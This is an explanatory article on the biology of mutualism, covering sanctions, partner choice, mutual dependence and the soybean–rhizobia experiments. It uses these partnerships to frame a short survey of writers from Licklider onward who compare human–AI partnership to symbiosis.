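# Mutualism breakdown and endosymbiosis as analogies for human–AI partnership

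## Partnerships between species and the comparison with humans and AI

Mutualism is an interaction between two species in which each does better than it would without the other. For example, fungi in and around the roots of most land plants supply them with phosphorus and other minerals and receive carbon in return. Some mutualisms have lasted for hundreds of millions of years. Others ended when one partner became a parasite or the two separated. In a few cases, one partner moved inside the other and became part of it. Since 1960, writers on computing have used such partnerships as a model for people and machines. Several authors now draw opposite lessons from them about the future of humans and artificial intelligence (AI).

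### The biological terms

Symbiosis, the broadest term, means a close, long-lasting association between different species, whether helpful or harmful. The botanist Anton de Bary coined it in the 1870s. Tamarit and Andersson recount in *Rethinking microbial symbioses* (2020) that his examples ranged from lichens to the microbes that cause disease in plants and animals. Some later biologists used the word only for helpful associations. According to *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026), biologists have mostly returned to de Bary's broad sense, while everyday speech has kept the narrow one.

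Biologists call the larger partner the host, and the smaller one that lives in or on it the symbiont. *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled freshwater creature a little over a tenth of a millimetre long, can host about 700 cells of the green alga *Chlorella variabilis*, according to *Mitochondrial density and cell area changes in the ciliate Paramecium bursaria* (Asari and Kodama, 2026). These symbionts supply oxygen and sugars, and the host supplies nitrogen and carbon dioxide.

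"Doing better" here means having higher fitness, which is an organism's reproductive success relative to others in its population. Experimenters can measure fitness directly in *Paramecium* by removing the algae from some hosts and comparing how fast hosts with and without algae multiply. In parasitism, one species gains fitness and the other loses it. *Rickettsia* bacteria, for example, are parasites that live and multiply inside the cells of other organisms, harming their hosts.

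An association is obligate for a partner that can no longer survive or reproduce alone, and facultative for one that can. Aphids and the bacterium *Buchnera aphidicola*, which supplies them with amino acids their diet lacks, are obligate partners. *Paramecium* and its algae can be either obligate or facultative partners. Minter, Lowe and colleagues (2018), in *Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis*, found pairs in which both partners could live apart, pairs in which neither could, and pairs in which only the host depended on the association. The host strain that could not survive without algae also had the lowest growth rate with them, so greater dependence on a partner does not necessarily mean greater benefit from it.

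*Buchnera* also takes part in endosymbiosis, a symbiosis in which one partner, the endosymbiont, lives inside the other's cells or body. Some organelles, which are working parts of a cell, began as endosymbionts. For example, the chloroplast, where plants carry out photosynthesis, descends from a free-living cyanobacterium. The textbook chapter *Endosymbiosis* (2022) gives a practical test for telling organelles from endosymbionts: an organelle relies on proteins imported from the host cell for some functions beyond nutrition.

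These definitions are easier to state than to apply. Asari and Kodama call the *Paramecium* association a mutualism, but Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues (2019), in *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*, review measurements that suggest only the host benefits. Hosts with algae grow more slowly than hosts without them in the dark, but benefit greatly from the algae in bright light. The algae grow faster outside the host at every light level tested. On those figures the host is exploiting its algae, although biologists have suggested that the host may repay them in other ways, such as by sheltering them from viruses. Corals look similar, since their algae double in about three days when free but take 70 to 100 days inside the coral. Nobody knows how many textbook mutualisms would fail the same test because, as Hoang, Morran and Gerardo noted in *Experimental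 Evolution as an Underutilized Tool for Studying Beneficial Animal–Microbe Interactions* (2016), many studies have measured what microbes do for hosts but few have measured the reverse.

Whether a party does better with its partner than without it also depends on what "without" means. Sørensen and colleagues describe a mathematical model, published by Law and Dieckmann in 1998, in which a host captures free-living organisms that must use resources to defend themselves against capture. If defence takes enough resources, a captive reproduces faster than its free relatives. Sørensen and colleagues count the result as a mutualism, because both parties now do better together than apart. Yet the captive would do better still if the host did not exist, because it would need neither to defend itself nor to feed a host. Measured against this no-interaction baseline, the captive is worse off, and the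 association is not a mutualism by the definition at the head of this section. Two people can therefore agree on every growth rate and still disagree about whether the partnership is good for the weaker side.

### Why lasting cooperation needs an explanation

Helping a partner uses resources. An alga that exports sugar has less left for its own growth, and a root fungus that supplies phosphorus has less for itself. Suppose two strains of symbiont share a host that feeds both equally, but only one gives anything back. The other strain keeps more for its own growth. If it leaves ten descendants for every nine left by the helpful strain, then starting as one cell in a thousand it makes up half the population after about 66 generations, and 22 generations later it outnumbers the helpers ten to one. Biologists call a partner a cheater if it gains fitness by giving less than others of its kind,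 to its partner's detriment. The term doesn't imply intention. A bacterium that has lost the gene for a product that takes a lot of energy to make is a cheater if the loss raises its own fitness and harms the host.

The host would also keep more of its resources by taking what the symbiont provides and returning less. If both sides give less, the exchange should dwindle to nothing.

Two well-known answers to this problem within one species do not easily carry over to partnerships between species. Kin selection explains help between relatives: a gene for helping can spread if the helped individuals are likely to carry copies of it. But an alga and a *Paramecium* are not relatives. Reciprocity explains help between non-relatives who meet repeatedly and repay each other's last move, but it requires them to recognise individuals and remember what they did, and it weakens when partners mix. Sørensen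 and colleagues credit the theorist Steven Frank with observing that symbioses between species therefore fall outside both explanations.

Yet mutualisms are widespread. Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, put the age of the partnership between plants and root fungi at more than 400 million years. Biologists have also found cheaters in mutualisms, but the cheaters generally haven't destroyed them. *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms* (2018) cites evidence that helpers and cheaters can coexist over long evolutionary periods. So the simple argument is incomplete, and most of the theory of mutualism is an attempt to find what it leaves out.

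Grasso and colleagues think the search may have started from an exaggerated fear. In their computer model, one plant trades carbon for phosphorus with one fungus over ten rounds of growth, and neither can choose its partner. Each organism grows only as much as its scarcer nutrient allows. The researchers tried 231 combinations of how well the plant gathers its own phosphorus and how well the fungus gathers its own carbon. Stable mutualism evolved in 66% of them, though parasitism and extinction also occurred. Mutualism often evolved because, under this growth rule, a fungus that is short of carbon gains nothing by hoarding phosphorus. If it starves its plant of phosphorus, the plant grows less and has less carbon to pass on in the next round.

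This correction is useful because it removes the assumption that a partner always loses something by giving, but it does not fully solve the puzzle. If a plant has only one fungus, a fungus that harms the plant suffers all the consequences itself. But real plants have several fungal partners at once, as Grasso and colleagues acknowledge, so a fungus that gives little can live off a plant that the other fungi keep healthy.

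### Persistence, breakdown and absorption

A mutualism can persist, break down, or end in absorption. If it persists, the partners remain separate organisms and both continue to benefit. It breaks down when a partner becomes parasitic, abandons the association, switches to another partner, or goes extinct. In absorption, an endosymbiont loses its independence and becomes part of its host, as the ancestors of chloroplasts and mitochondria did.

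Partnerships between plants and root fungi have both persisted and broken down. Many plant lineages still associate with the type of fungus their ancestors had 400 million years ago. During the Jurassic and Late Cretaceous, others lost the ability to associate with it and formed partnerships with newly evolved types. Some lineages no longer partner with fungi at all.

A single association can also shift between mutualism and parasitism, sometimes very fast, and a change of surroundings may be enough to cause it. *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* treats every symbiont as bringing its host both benefits and costs, and calls it a mutualist when the benefits are larger. By that definition, anything that alters the balance can change whether a symbiont counts as a mutualist, even if neither organism changes. For example, the algae inside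 a *Paramecium* become a burden in the dark, and if the darkness continues, the *Paramecium* eventually digests or expels them. A symbiont can also help and harm its host at the same time. *Mutualism in disguise* (2026) describes a parasite of mosquitoes that also helps its host produce eggs.

Evolution can move an association further, even making a parasite indispensable to its host. Sørensen and colleagues recount a 1972 report by the biologist Kwang Jeon, who studied a laboratory culture of amoebae infected with rod-shaped bacteria. The infected amoebae were smaller, grew more slowly and tolerated hunger poorly, and some died. Jeon kept the culture going for five years without selecting for any particular outcome. By the end, the amoebae grew normally while carrying as many bacteria as before. He then swapped nuclei between these amoebae and the ancestral kind, and found that the nucleus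 from the infected line could no longer survive without the bacteria.

Sørensen and colleagues call the result a mutualism, and by one measure it is, since the amoebae now die without their bacteria. But the amoebae's reported growth had only returned to normal, and the experiment gives no sign that they were better off than their uninfected ancestors. The chapter *Endosymbiosis* raises the same doubt about mitochondria. Mitochondria and their host cells now can't live without each other, but this doesn't prove that both benefited when the relationship began.

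Partnerships can also form in less than five years. *Single mutation makes Escherichia coli an insect mutualist* (2022) reports that the common gut bacterium could support a stinkbug's survival and reproduction after one mutation disrupted a system regulating many of its genes. Partnerships can also loosen or end. The family tree of *Chlorella* indicates that its lineages have entered and left symbiosis several times. In experiments by Minter and colleagues, pairs that could live apart grew faster together than dependent pairs did, which suggests that selection may often keep such partners separable. Because this record contains precedents for almost any course of events, a useful analogy with humans and AI has to compare the conditions behind each precedent, case by case.

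### Licklider's fig tree and wasp

The comparison entered computing through *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), by the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. The paper opens with a fig tree and its pollinator, a wasp whose larva lives and feeds in the fig's ovary. "The tree cannot reproduce without the insect; the insect cannot eat without the tree," Licklider wrote, and he called the pair a productive and thriving partnership. The relationship is an obligate mutualism in the terms above, and he used "symbiosis" in the narrow, cooperative sense.

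Licklider wanted a person and a computer to work through a problem together, fast enough for each to respond to the other. He thought that no such partnership existed yet. A tool that extended its operator's arm or eye did not qualify, because only one party contributed anything of its own. The large automated systems of the time, in which people did whatever the engineers had failed to automate, did not qualify either. He kept a record of his own working hours in 1957 to find out what the computer might take over, and concluded that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding data, converting them to comparable units, plotting graphs. He proposed that machines do that work while people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results.

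The fig and the wasp fit Licklider's proposal loosely. Both reproduce, and neither can exist without the other, whereas people in 1960 could do without computers, and computers had no reproduction for a partnership to affect. Licklider also measured success differently from a biologist. He looked at joint output, expecting a person and a computer together to think more effectively than a person alone. A mutualism requires each partner to gain, and a pair can produce more while one partner ends up with less.

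Licklider's "Man-Computer Symbiosis", the founding document of the analogy, treats the partnership as temporary. People would set the goals "at least in the early years". Licklider was willing to concede that machines would one day dominate thinking, and he guessed that the partnership might last 15 years, or 10, or 500, before that happened.

### Who draws the comparison now

For AI systems that might outgrow people in this way, much depends on alignment, the degree to which their goals include what is good for humans. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, collects arguments that humans can stay safe without relying on alignment. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson holds that people keep bargaining power as long as AI complements their work and leaves them indispensable. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks well-paid jobs may survive even if AI is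 better at every task, because the supply of AI is limited. He makes an exception for a world where energy that keeps humans alive could be turned into more computing. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist, expects AI to remain subservient because humans set its goals. As Mohseni reports them, these arguments concern wages, bargaining and control, and Mohseni calls what they have in common "mutualism".

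Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, borrows more directly from ecology and argues that a partnership between humans and AI can be stable under suitable governance but is fragile with too little or too much. Mohseni concludes that such a partnership is unstable once AI becomes far more capable than humans, unless the AI is aligned with them and stays so. *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (2025) applies the biological question to chatbots already in use. In its model of one person and one machine, the machine learns about the person's surroundings through the prompts, and its guesses become more plausible to the person, who can check them only by going back to those surroundings.

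The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey uses absorption as a precedent in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). He argues that humans and AI could together become a new evolutionary individual, a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole, so that selection acts on it. He and Michael Hochberg returned to the idea in a 2025 opinion article, which the Santa Fe Institute summarised in *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). On this view, humans and AI might no longer be two parties whose gains could be counted separately.

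## Theory: the conditions under which partners keep cooperating

The argument that cheaters should destroy a mutualism assumes that a symbiont gets the same from its host whether it helps or not. If giving less also means getting less, helpers can outcompete cheaters. Biologists have described five conditions that can favor helping. The partners may reproduce together, so a symbiont that harms its host has fewer descendants. The host may choose helpful partners, or impose sanctions on unhelpful ones. Helping may have no downside for the helper. Or the partners may depend on each other so heavily that neither can damage the other without harming itself.

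In 1991 James Bull and William Rice separated partner choice, in which an organism directs cooperation to better partners, from partner fidelity feedback, in which a benefit automatically returns to its giver because the two partners stay together. Joel Sachs and colleagues reviewed these and other mechanisms in 2004. Kevin Foster and Tom Wenseleers then worked out that, for all such feedbacks, enough of the benefit must return to the individual that gave the help, or to its relatives. *Cheating can stabilize cooperation in mutualisms* (Foster and Kokko, 2006) restates this result. The symbionts sharing a host must therefore be closely related, or the host must treat them differently, and the association must last long enough for the benefit to return.

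### Shared reproduction

Symbionts can pass from parent to offspring (vertical transmission), or each new host can acquire them from its surroundings or from other hosts (horizontal transmission). Under strictly vertical transmission, a symbiont's descendants can live only in its host's descendants, so a symbiont that reduces its host's offspring by a fifth also reduces the hosts available to its own descendants by a fifth. According to Sørensen and colleagues, the theorist Steven Frank found that the two partners' interests align fully only if they always disperse together and reproduce synchronously.

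Vertical transmission alone is not enough to maintain cooperation, because strains within one host may still compete. Suppose a host carries two strains in equal numbers and passes the same number of symbionts to each offspring. One strain then evolves to multiply faster, so it fills two-thirds of the places in each offspring instead of half, but the host has a fifth fewer offspring. The fast strain now leaves 0.8 × 2/3, or about 0.53, descendants for every 0.5 it left before. It gains at the expense of the host and the other strain. If it were the only strain in the host, faster growth would bring no such gain.

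Unequal inheritance can also make the partners' interests diverge. *Wolbachia* bacteria, which infect many insects, pass through the mother's eggs but not through sperm, so the bacteria in a host's sons are not passed on. *Evolution of symbiosis with resource allocation from fecundity to survival* (Fukui, 2014) describes *Wolbachia* as a parasite of the fruit fly's reproductive system that also protects the fly against a virus.

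Many mutualisms last without shared reproduction. Bobtail squid collect their light-producing bacteria from seawater, and deep-sea tube worms and legumes also acquire their bacteria anew in each generation. Sørensen and colleagues conclude that vertical transmission is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable mutualism. Vertical transmission is also weak evidence of whether a symbiont would be better off alone. The algae in *Paramecium* are passed to its offspring and divide in step with their host, yet they grow faster outside it.

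### Sanctions and the chance of detection

Legumes, such as peas and soybeans, have been the main test case for theories of sanctions. Their partners are rhizobia, soil bacteria that live in root swellings called nodules. Rhizobia fix nitrogen, meaning they convert nitrogen gas from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them carbon in return. In *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, West, Kiers and colleagues (2002) asked why rhizobia use resources to fix nitrogen when they could use them to reproduce.

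There were already two explanations for why rhizobia fix nitrogen for their host plant. Fixing nitrogen might make the plant release more substances useful to the rhizobia's relatives in the nearby soil, or it might make the plant grow larger and so have more to give. West and colleagues built models that gave evidence against both. One plant usually houses several unrelated strains, so a strain that fixes nitrogen uses its own resources to do so, while its competitors on the same roots share in the plant's growth. West and colleagues proposed instead that the plant uses sanctions, which are losses imposed on a partner that fails to contribute.

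A short calculation shows how strict sanctions must be. Give a fitness of 1 to a symbiont that provides nothing and goes unpunished. If helping costs 0.1, a helper has a fitness of 0.9. The host detects a shirker with probability q and then cuts its fitness by s, so a shirker's average fitness is 1 − qs. Helping wins when

q × s > 0.1.

If a sanction halves a shirker's fitness (s = 0.5), the host must detect more than one shirker in five for helping to be the better strategy. If the sanction kills the shirker (s = 1), the host must detect more than one in ten. If s is 0.1 or less, helping is never the better strategy, even if the host detects every shirker.

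Mistakes make the condition harder to meet. If the host wrongly punishes helpers with probability e, the condition becomes (q − e) × s > 0.1. With e = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the host must now detect more than 30% of shirkers. If it punished helpers and shirkers equally often, partners would have no reason to help, however severe the sanctions.

Small reductions in effort are another difficulty. A symbiont that withholds a tenth of its help saves only 0.01, but the host has a much smaller difference to detect. If the sanction is proportional to the shortfall, it falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and the host must still detect more than one case in five to deter it. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, likewise infer that if slightly worse partners gain by diverting resources to themselves, sanctions must respond to slight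 differences. Otherwise help could decline in steps too small for the host to notice.

In a companion paper, also titled *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, West, Kiers and colleagues show that a plant can benefit from imposing sanctions, because it supplies more resources to the nodules that give more nitrogen. If sanctions reduced the host's fitness and the benefit went to other hosts, selection should remove them. Akçay and Simms (2011), in *Negotiation, sanctions and context dependency in the legume-rhizobium mutualism*, model the exchange as a biochemical negotiation between a plant and its nodules, in which sanctions emerge as differences in reward. In these models, a plant needs no separate system of punishment because it only has to allocate its carbon where the return is better.

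Experiments support the premise that plants respond to performance. Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues found that soybeans penalise rhizobia prevented from fixing nitrogen (*Host sanctions and the legume-rhizobium mutualism*), and Underwood and Poole found that pea plants compare nodules across the whole root system (*Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, 2026). If a plant sanctions strains by comparing them, its treatment of a mediocre strain depends on the other strains present, so the same strain may prosper on one plant and suffer on another.

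A host may also lack the resources to enforce cooperation. Sørensen and colleagues describe a model by Frank in which individuals invest in policing, his term for suppressing competition within the group. Well-supplied individuals doubled their investment, while poorly supplied ones invested nothing.

### Feedback in place of detection

A host that cannot detect shirkers may still reward help. Suppose one symbiont's help makes the host grow, and the larger host returns extra resources worth a total of B units of fitness to all its symbionts. If the helper's strain makes up a fraction p of those symbionts, the strain gets back p × B. Selection then favors helping when p × B exceeds 0.1, the fitness lost by helping.

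If B = 0.3, a strain that has the host to itself recovers 0.3, three times the 0.1 it gives up by helping. With two equally common strains, a helper's strain recovers 0.15 and still gains. With three it breaks even, and with ten it recovers only 0.03 and loses. West and colleagues identified this as the weakness in the argument that rhizobia benefit from a larger plant.

The helper must also be present when the return arrives. If only a quarter of symbionts stay that long, even a single strain recovers just 0.075 and loses by helping.

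Feedback and sanctions can add up, in which case helping wins when

(q × s) + (p × B) > 0.1.

With five equally common strains, feedback supplies 0.06 of the 0.10 incentive needed for cooperation, so a host that imposes a sanction of 0.5 needs to catch only 8% of shirkers instead of 20%. A host can therefore make up for poor detection by keeping its partners longer or by housing fewer strains.

Fukui's model shows why it matters that partners stay together. In the model, two strains of a symbiont exploit their partner, but one also spends resources on helping it. When offspring disperse at random, both strains are equally likely to meet a partner in good condition, so the benefit to the partner doesn't affect the difference between their growth rates. The helpful strain grows more slowly because of the cost of helping, and it declines however valuable its help is.

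Fukui then placed the two species on paired grids of 25 by 25 sites, where offspring could settle only next to their parents. Helpers still failed to spread in most cases. They succeeded when they gave up some reproduction to keep the host alive, while exploiting the host's reproduction to prolong their own lives. Both host and symbiont then stayed in place longer, and help given to a neighbour was more likely to benefit the helper's own lineage.

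### Partner choice and biological markets

Partner choice can act before an association begins, whereas a sanction applies only once a partner is already failing. A host meets several candidates and associates with the better ones. The rest get fewer resources, so selection favours symbionts that a host would choose. Reef fish, for example, can tolerate cleaner fish that remove their parasites and avoid those that bite off living tissue.

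Choosing a partner in advance works only if the host can distinguish good partners from bad ones. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* describes an experiment in which pea plants could not distinguish a nitrogen-fixing strain from an otherwise identical non-fixing mutant before nodules formed, so they could not prevent useless nodules from forming. A host in this position must rely on information it gets after the partner has entered.

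In the 1990s, Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein extended the idea of partner choice into biological market theory, which treats partners as traders whose terms depend on supply and demand. A party's outside option is what it could obtain elsewhere, including by living alone. This option determines its disagreement point, which is how well it would do if bargaining with the current partner failed.

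Suppose a plant gains by giving up to 10 units of carbon for a parcel of phosphorus, and a fungus uses 2 units to supply it. With one plant and one fungus, any amount between 2 and 10 leaves both better off. If there are two fungi and the plant still needs only one parcel, the fungus left without a partner does better by accepting less carbon, so competition pushes the amount down towards 2. If there are two plants and one fungus, the amount rises towards 10. The phosphorus is equally useful to a plant in each case, but the partner that is easier to replace gets less from the exchange.

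This can happen without plants or fungi calculating anything. If a plant can direct its carbon accurately, a fungus that delivers less phosphorus per unit of carbon than its rivals loses carbon to them. Competition can shrink a trader's gain, but it should not leave the trader worse off than it would be alone, as long as it can live without the exchange. A captive symbiont lacks this protection because it cannot live without the exchange.

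Grasso and colleagues point out that market models assume partner choice from the start. Many market-based models of plants and root fungi also fix each partner as helpful or harmful for the whole run. Such models can show which partners a plant should favour, but not how a mutualist might evolve into a parasite.

### How choice can undermine itself

If hosts choose well, poor partners become rare, and choosing then brings little benefit. Foster and Kokko modeled this problem with a host that carries many unrelated symbiont strains. Three traits evolve: how much the host gives, how choosy it is, and how much each symbiont gives.

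The host's choosiness, c, ranges from 0 to 3, and a symbiont's cooperation, b, from 0 to 1. The host favours each symbiont in proportion to e^(bc), where e is about 2.718. If half the symbionts cooperate fully and half don't cooperate at all, a choosiness of 1 raises the cooperators' share of the host's favour from 50% to 73%, and a choosiness of 3 raises it to 95%. If every symbiont cooperates fully, their share is 100% at any level of choosiness, but being choosy still harms the host, by 0.1 per unit in the main simulations, and also harms the symbionts somewhat.

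In the simulations, host choice and cooperation often spread together at first. Poor symbionts then disappeared, and hosts that no longer used resources to choose left more offspring. Once most hosts had stopped choosing, uncooperative symbionts spread again, and the hosts then evolved to give less too. A mutualism could therefore collapse because choice had removed the poor symbionts that made choosing useful.

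A steady supply of poor partners prevented this. Foster and Kokko brought in symbionts each generation from an outside population as varied as the original. When immigrants made up one symbiont in 100,000, cooperation collapsed. At one in 10,000, choice and cooperation rose and fell in cycles, and at one in 100 they were stable. Mutation had a similar effect when a tenth of the symbionts at each level of cooperation dropped to the next level down every generation. These figures apply to one set of costs, and nothing would select against choice if choosing had no cost. But the model can explain why biologists find cheaters in long-lasting mutualisms, because the presence of cheaters makes it worthwhile for hosts to remain choosy.

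### When discrimination and service evolve together

*From friend to foe and back* (Jäger, Schurr and Allhoff, 2025) proposes a different solution to this paradox. In its model, a host adjusts how often it interacts with a partner, without comparing that partner with others. The partner always gains from an interaction, but the host may gain or lose, so the association can move between mutualism and parasitism ("antagonism" in the paper). The host's response could represent partner choice or a sanction. Jäger and colleagues treat both, along with partner fidelity feedback, as cases of one principle, that the host's response depends on the service it receives.

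Two traits evolve. One, β, is the host's net gain or loss from a single interaction. The other, α, is the host's ability to discriminate. The frequency of interaction is

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)).

A host that does not discriminate (α = 0) interacts with any partner at a frequency, f, of 0.5. With α = 2, the frequency rises to 0.88 for a partner that gives the host a benefit, β, of 1 and falls to 0.12 for one that causes a loss of 1. The host's fitness from the association is fβ − 0.1α, where 0.1α is the fitness lost to discriminating. At the standard settings, the partner's fitness is f × (3.2 − 0.6β). Each extra unit of benefit to the host therefore reduces the partner's gain per interaction by 0.6, but it can also increase how often they interact. Each trait changes in whichever direction raises its bearer's fitness.

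These rules lead to two stable end states. Solving the equations at the standard settings gives a mutualism with β of about 1.0 and α of about 2.1, and a parasitism with β of about −0.6 and α of about 0.3. In the mutualism, the host's fitness gain is about 0.7 and the partner's about 2.3. In the parasitism, the host loses about 0.3 and the partner gains about 1.6. Both do worse under parasitism, but selection keeps them there because a small change by either one alone would lower its own fitness further.

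The starting point and the relative speed of evolution determine which state a pair reaches. When the partner evolved 20 times faster than the host, mutualism generally required a host that could already discriminate, with α of at least about 0.55. This case is probably common, because microbes usually evolve faster than their hosts. Some hosts may have had this ability before the partnership began. Legumes, for instance, probably sent carbon to roots in nitrogen-rich soil before they had rhizobia. Sørensen and colleagues doubt that such pre-existing safeguards can explain the origin of mutualisms in general, and suggest that many safeguards evolved only after a host began exploiting its symbiont.

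When the two species evolved at similar speeds, mutualism could arise even if the host started with no discrimination. A very generous partner gave the host time to evolve discrimination before the partner's service declined. A very harmful partner could also lead to mutualism, because it selected so strongly for discrimination that the partner then had to become helpful. Mildly harmful partners selected for discrimination too weakly. Some of these pairs became mutualists briefly and then returned to parasitism, because the host lost its discrimination while the partner was nearly harmless. When the host evolved 20 times faster than the partner, it lost its discrimination so quickly that parasites almost never became lasting mutualists.

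A gradual rise in costs can also end an established mutualism abruptly. Jäger and colleagues raised the partner's cost of service from 0.6 per unit of benefit, and the stable mutualism vanished at about 0.8. It also vanished when the host's cost of discrimination rose from 0.1 to about 0.26. Beyond either threshold, the partner gives less, so discriminating brings the host a smaller return. The host then discriminates less, which lets the partner give still less. Lowering the cost again does not restore the mutualism, because the parasitic state remains stable at the lower cost.

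According to Jäger and colleagues, nobody had yet looked for such a tipping point in living organisms. Some experiments have found that rhizobia evolve to cooperate less in nitrogen-rich soil, where the plant needs them less, but they did not raise nitrogen in steps or test whether the change could be reversed. The model also holds all burdens on the partners fixed, whereas rhizobia might evolve to fix nitrogen using less energy.

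The proposed answer to the paradox of choice depends heavily on the formula for f. Under this formula, discrimination benefits the host even when all partners are good, because it raises the frequency of interaction from 0.5 towards 1. The model does not include a host that always accepts every partner. If all partners were good, such a host would receive the full benefit without losing fitness by discriminating, and Foster and Kokko's problem would return. Jäger and colleagues acknowledge that large differences among partners could change their results. In simulations of individual organisms, large-effect mutations sometimes moved a pair from one stable state to the other.

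### Help that costs the helper nothing

Cheating brings no advantage if helping is free. For instance, a bacterium that releases a waste product another species can use would save nothing by holding it back. Foster and Kokko credit this idea of by-product benefits to Richard Connor, who set it out in 1986. Fukui reports a model by Genkai-Kato and Yamamura in which a parasite that released a useful waste product became a mutualist even under horizontal transmission. By-product help therefore doesn't require shared reproduction or a host that can detect shirkers.

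Help of this kind lasts only while the helper loses nothing by giving it. If the helper's surroundings change and it can use the former waste itself, it loses something by giving the waste away, and the argument about cheaters applies again. The recipient may also want more than the helper discards. The helper would lose something by producing extra, and the by-product explanation would not cover that.

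An organism can also give away a valuable resource without reducing its own growth. In Grasso and colleagues' model of a plant and a fungus, each organism grows by the amount of whichever nutrient it has less of, carbon or phosphorus. In each round, the plant gathers carbon equal to its size and the fungus gathers phosphorus equal to its size, and then they trade.

Suppose both start at size 1, the plant can gather 0.1 units of phosphorus for itself, and the fungus can gather no carbon. If the plant gives away 40% of its carbon and the fungus gives away 40% of its phosphorus, the plant has 0.6 units of carbon and 0.5 of phosphorus and grows by 0.5. The fungus has 0.4 units of carbon and 0.6 of phosphorus and grows by 0.4. If the fungus gives only 30%, the plant grows by 0.4 instead of 0.5, but the fungus still grows by 0.4 because it is short of carbon and cannot use the phosphorus it kept.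 In the next round, the smaller plant passes on 0.56 units of carbon instead of 0.6, so the fungus grows less than it would have if it had given 40%.

Within a round, the fungus can gain at the plant's expense by withholding phosphorus only if both are short of it. Grasso and colleagues found many situations in which no change in trading could benefit one partner and harm the other, so cheating as they define it was impossible. Biologists disagree about that definition, which requires a cheater to do better than average and its partner to do worse than average. The model assumes that neither organism can store nutrients between rounds. A fungus that could save phosphorus might have more reason to withhold it.

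### Mutual dependence

If neither partner can live alone, each has a stake in the other's survival. Sørensen and colleagues summarise a 1999 list by Allen Herre and colleagues of factors that reduce conflict between partners, which includes obstacles to living independently. A symbiont that ruins an irreplaceable host loses its own source of food or shelter, while a partner that can live elsewhere loses less.

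Grasso and colleagues tested this by varying each organism's self-sufficiency, which they defined as the rate at which it could gather its scarce nutrient alone, as a percentage of a specialist's rate. Over up to 2,000 generations, each partner could evolve to give up to 100% of its speciality, or to take that same resource from the other. When both organisms were at most 75% self-sufficient, a stable mutualism was always possible. When either reached 95% or more, no stable exchange existed, and the simulations ended with the extinction of one or both. A quarter of the 231 combinations of self-sufficiency levels had no stable exchange.

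Grasso and colleagues found stable mutualism in 66% of combinations, but this is not the probability of reaching it. They counted an exchange as stable or semi-stable if at least one of 36 simulations that began there stayed there for 500 generations. Simulations that started elsewhere often ended in extinction, even in combinations where a stable mutualism existed. In another 8% of combinations, the stable range of exchange crossed the boundary between mutualism and parasitism, and the average association moved back and forth between them.

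Many of the simulated paths that ended in mutualism passed through parasitism. In some simulations, both organisms began by giving away so much that each did worse than with no exchange. One then gained at the other's expense before both came to benefit. Other paths led through parasitism to extinction, so observing parasitism at one moment does not establish where an association is heading. Parasitism could persist only if the exploited organism could gather some of its scarce nutrient itself, because a wholly dependent partner died.

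When each partner took resources from the other, the harm could escalate. An organism gained nothing directly by taking a nutrient it already had in plenty, but doing so weakened a partner that was taking resources from it. Individuals that did more damage had more offspring than their neighbours, until one or both populations died out. Biologists call this Darwinian extinction because natural selection causes it. More self-sufficient partners were more likely to escalate in this way.

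Dependence protects a partner only if the organism that harms it also suffers as a result. This is less likely on a real plant with several fungi than in the model's isolated pairs. One-sided dependence also gives the stronger partner no incentive to help the weaker one. In Law and Dieckmann's capture model, vertical transmission can trap a captive that would do better if its host did not exist.

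Dependence can also end. *The roles of tolerance in the evolution, maintenance and breakdown of mutualism* considers hosts that evolve to tolerate a partner that reduces their fitness instead of punishing it. Such a host might later evolve a way to obtain what the partner supplies with less loss of fitness, and then live without the partner. Comparative studies that Sørensen and colleagues cite suggest that mutual dependence evolves more readily in partnerships with vertical transmission. Dependence there may be both a result and a cause of lasting cooperation.

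## Controlled experiments on cheating, sanctions and transmission

A sanction deters cheating only if a symbiont loses more from being punished than it saves by withholding help. To test this in a living partnership, an experimenter has to stop a symbiont from helping and then count its descendants. Kiers and colleagues did this in 2003 with soybeans and their rhizobia.

### Soybeans in air without nitrogen

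Some rhizobia carry mutations that stop them fixing nitrogen, but these mutations may also affect their growth. Kiers and colleagues therefore used one normal nitrogen-fixing strain and replaced the nitrogen in the air around it with argon, an inert gas, while keeping oxygen at 20%. They estimated that the remaining traces of nitrogen allowed fixation at about 1% of the normal rate.

Eleven pairs of plants grew for three months with either air or the argon mixture around their whole root systems. But a plant in argon runs short of nitrogen, so it might have little to give any bacterium. The researchers therefore divided the roots of 12 other plants between two chambers, one with air and one with argon, so that both sets of nodules drew on the same leaves. They counted the rhizobia after five weeks. In a third set of experiments, which ran for 10 days, they chose two nodules of equal size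 on each plant, enclosed each in a chamber two centimetres across, and gave only one of them nitrogen.

At all three scales, nodules without nitrogen gas ended up with fewer rhizobia, and the bacteria's reproductive success fell by about 50%. About half as many rhizobia escaped into the sand or water around the roots. Rhizobia that had fixed nitrogen also survived better during five months in sterile sand, so those that hadn't did not make up for their lower numbers by surviving longer. On the divided root systems, the nodules and roots weighed less on the argon side.

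Kiers and colleagues calculated that a nitrogen shortage inside the nodule, without any action by the plant, was unlikely to have limited the bacteria's growth, because even 1% of normal fixation would have supplied enough nitrogen for the bacteria to quadruple in 10 days.

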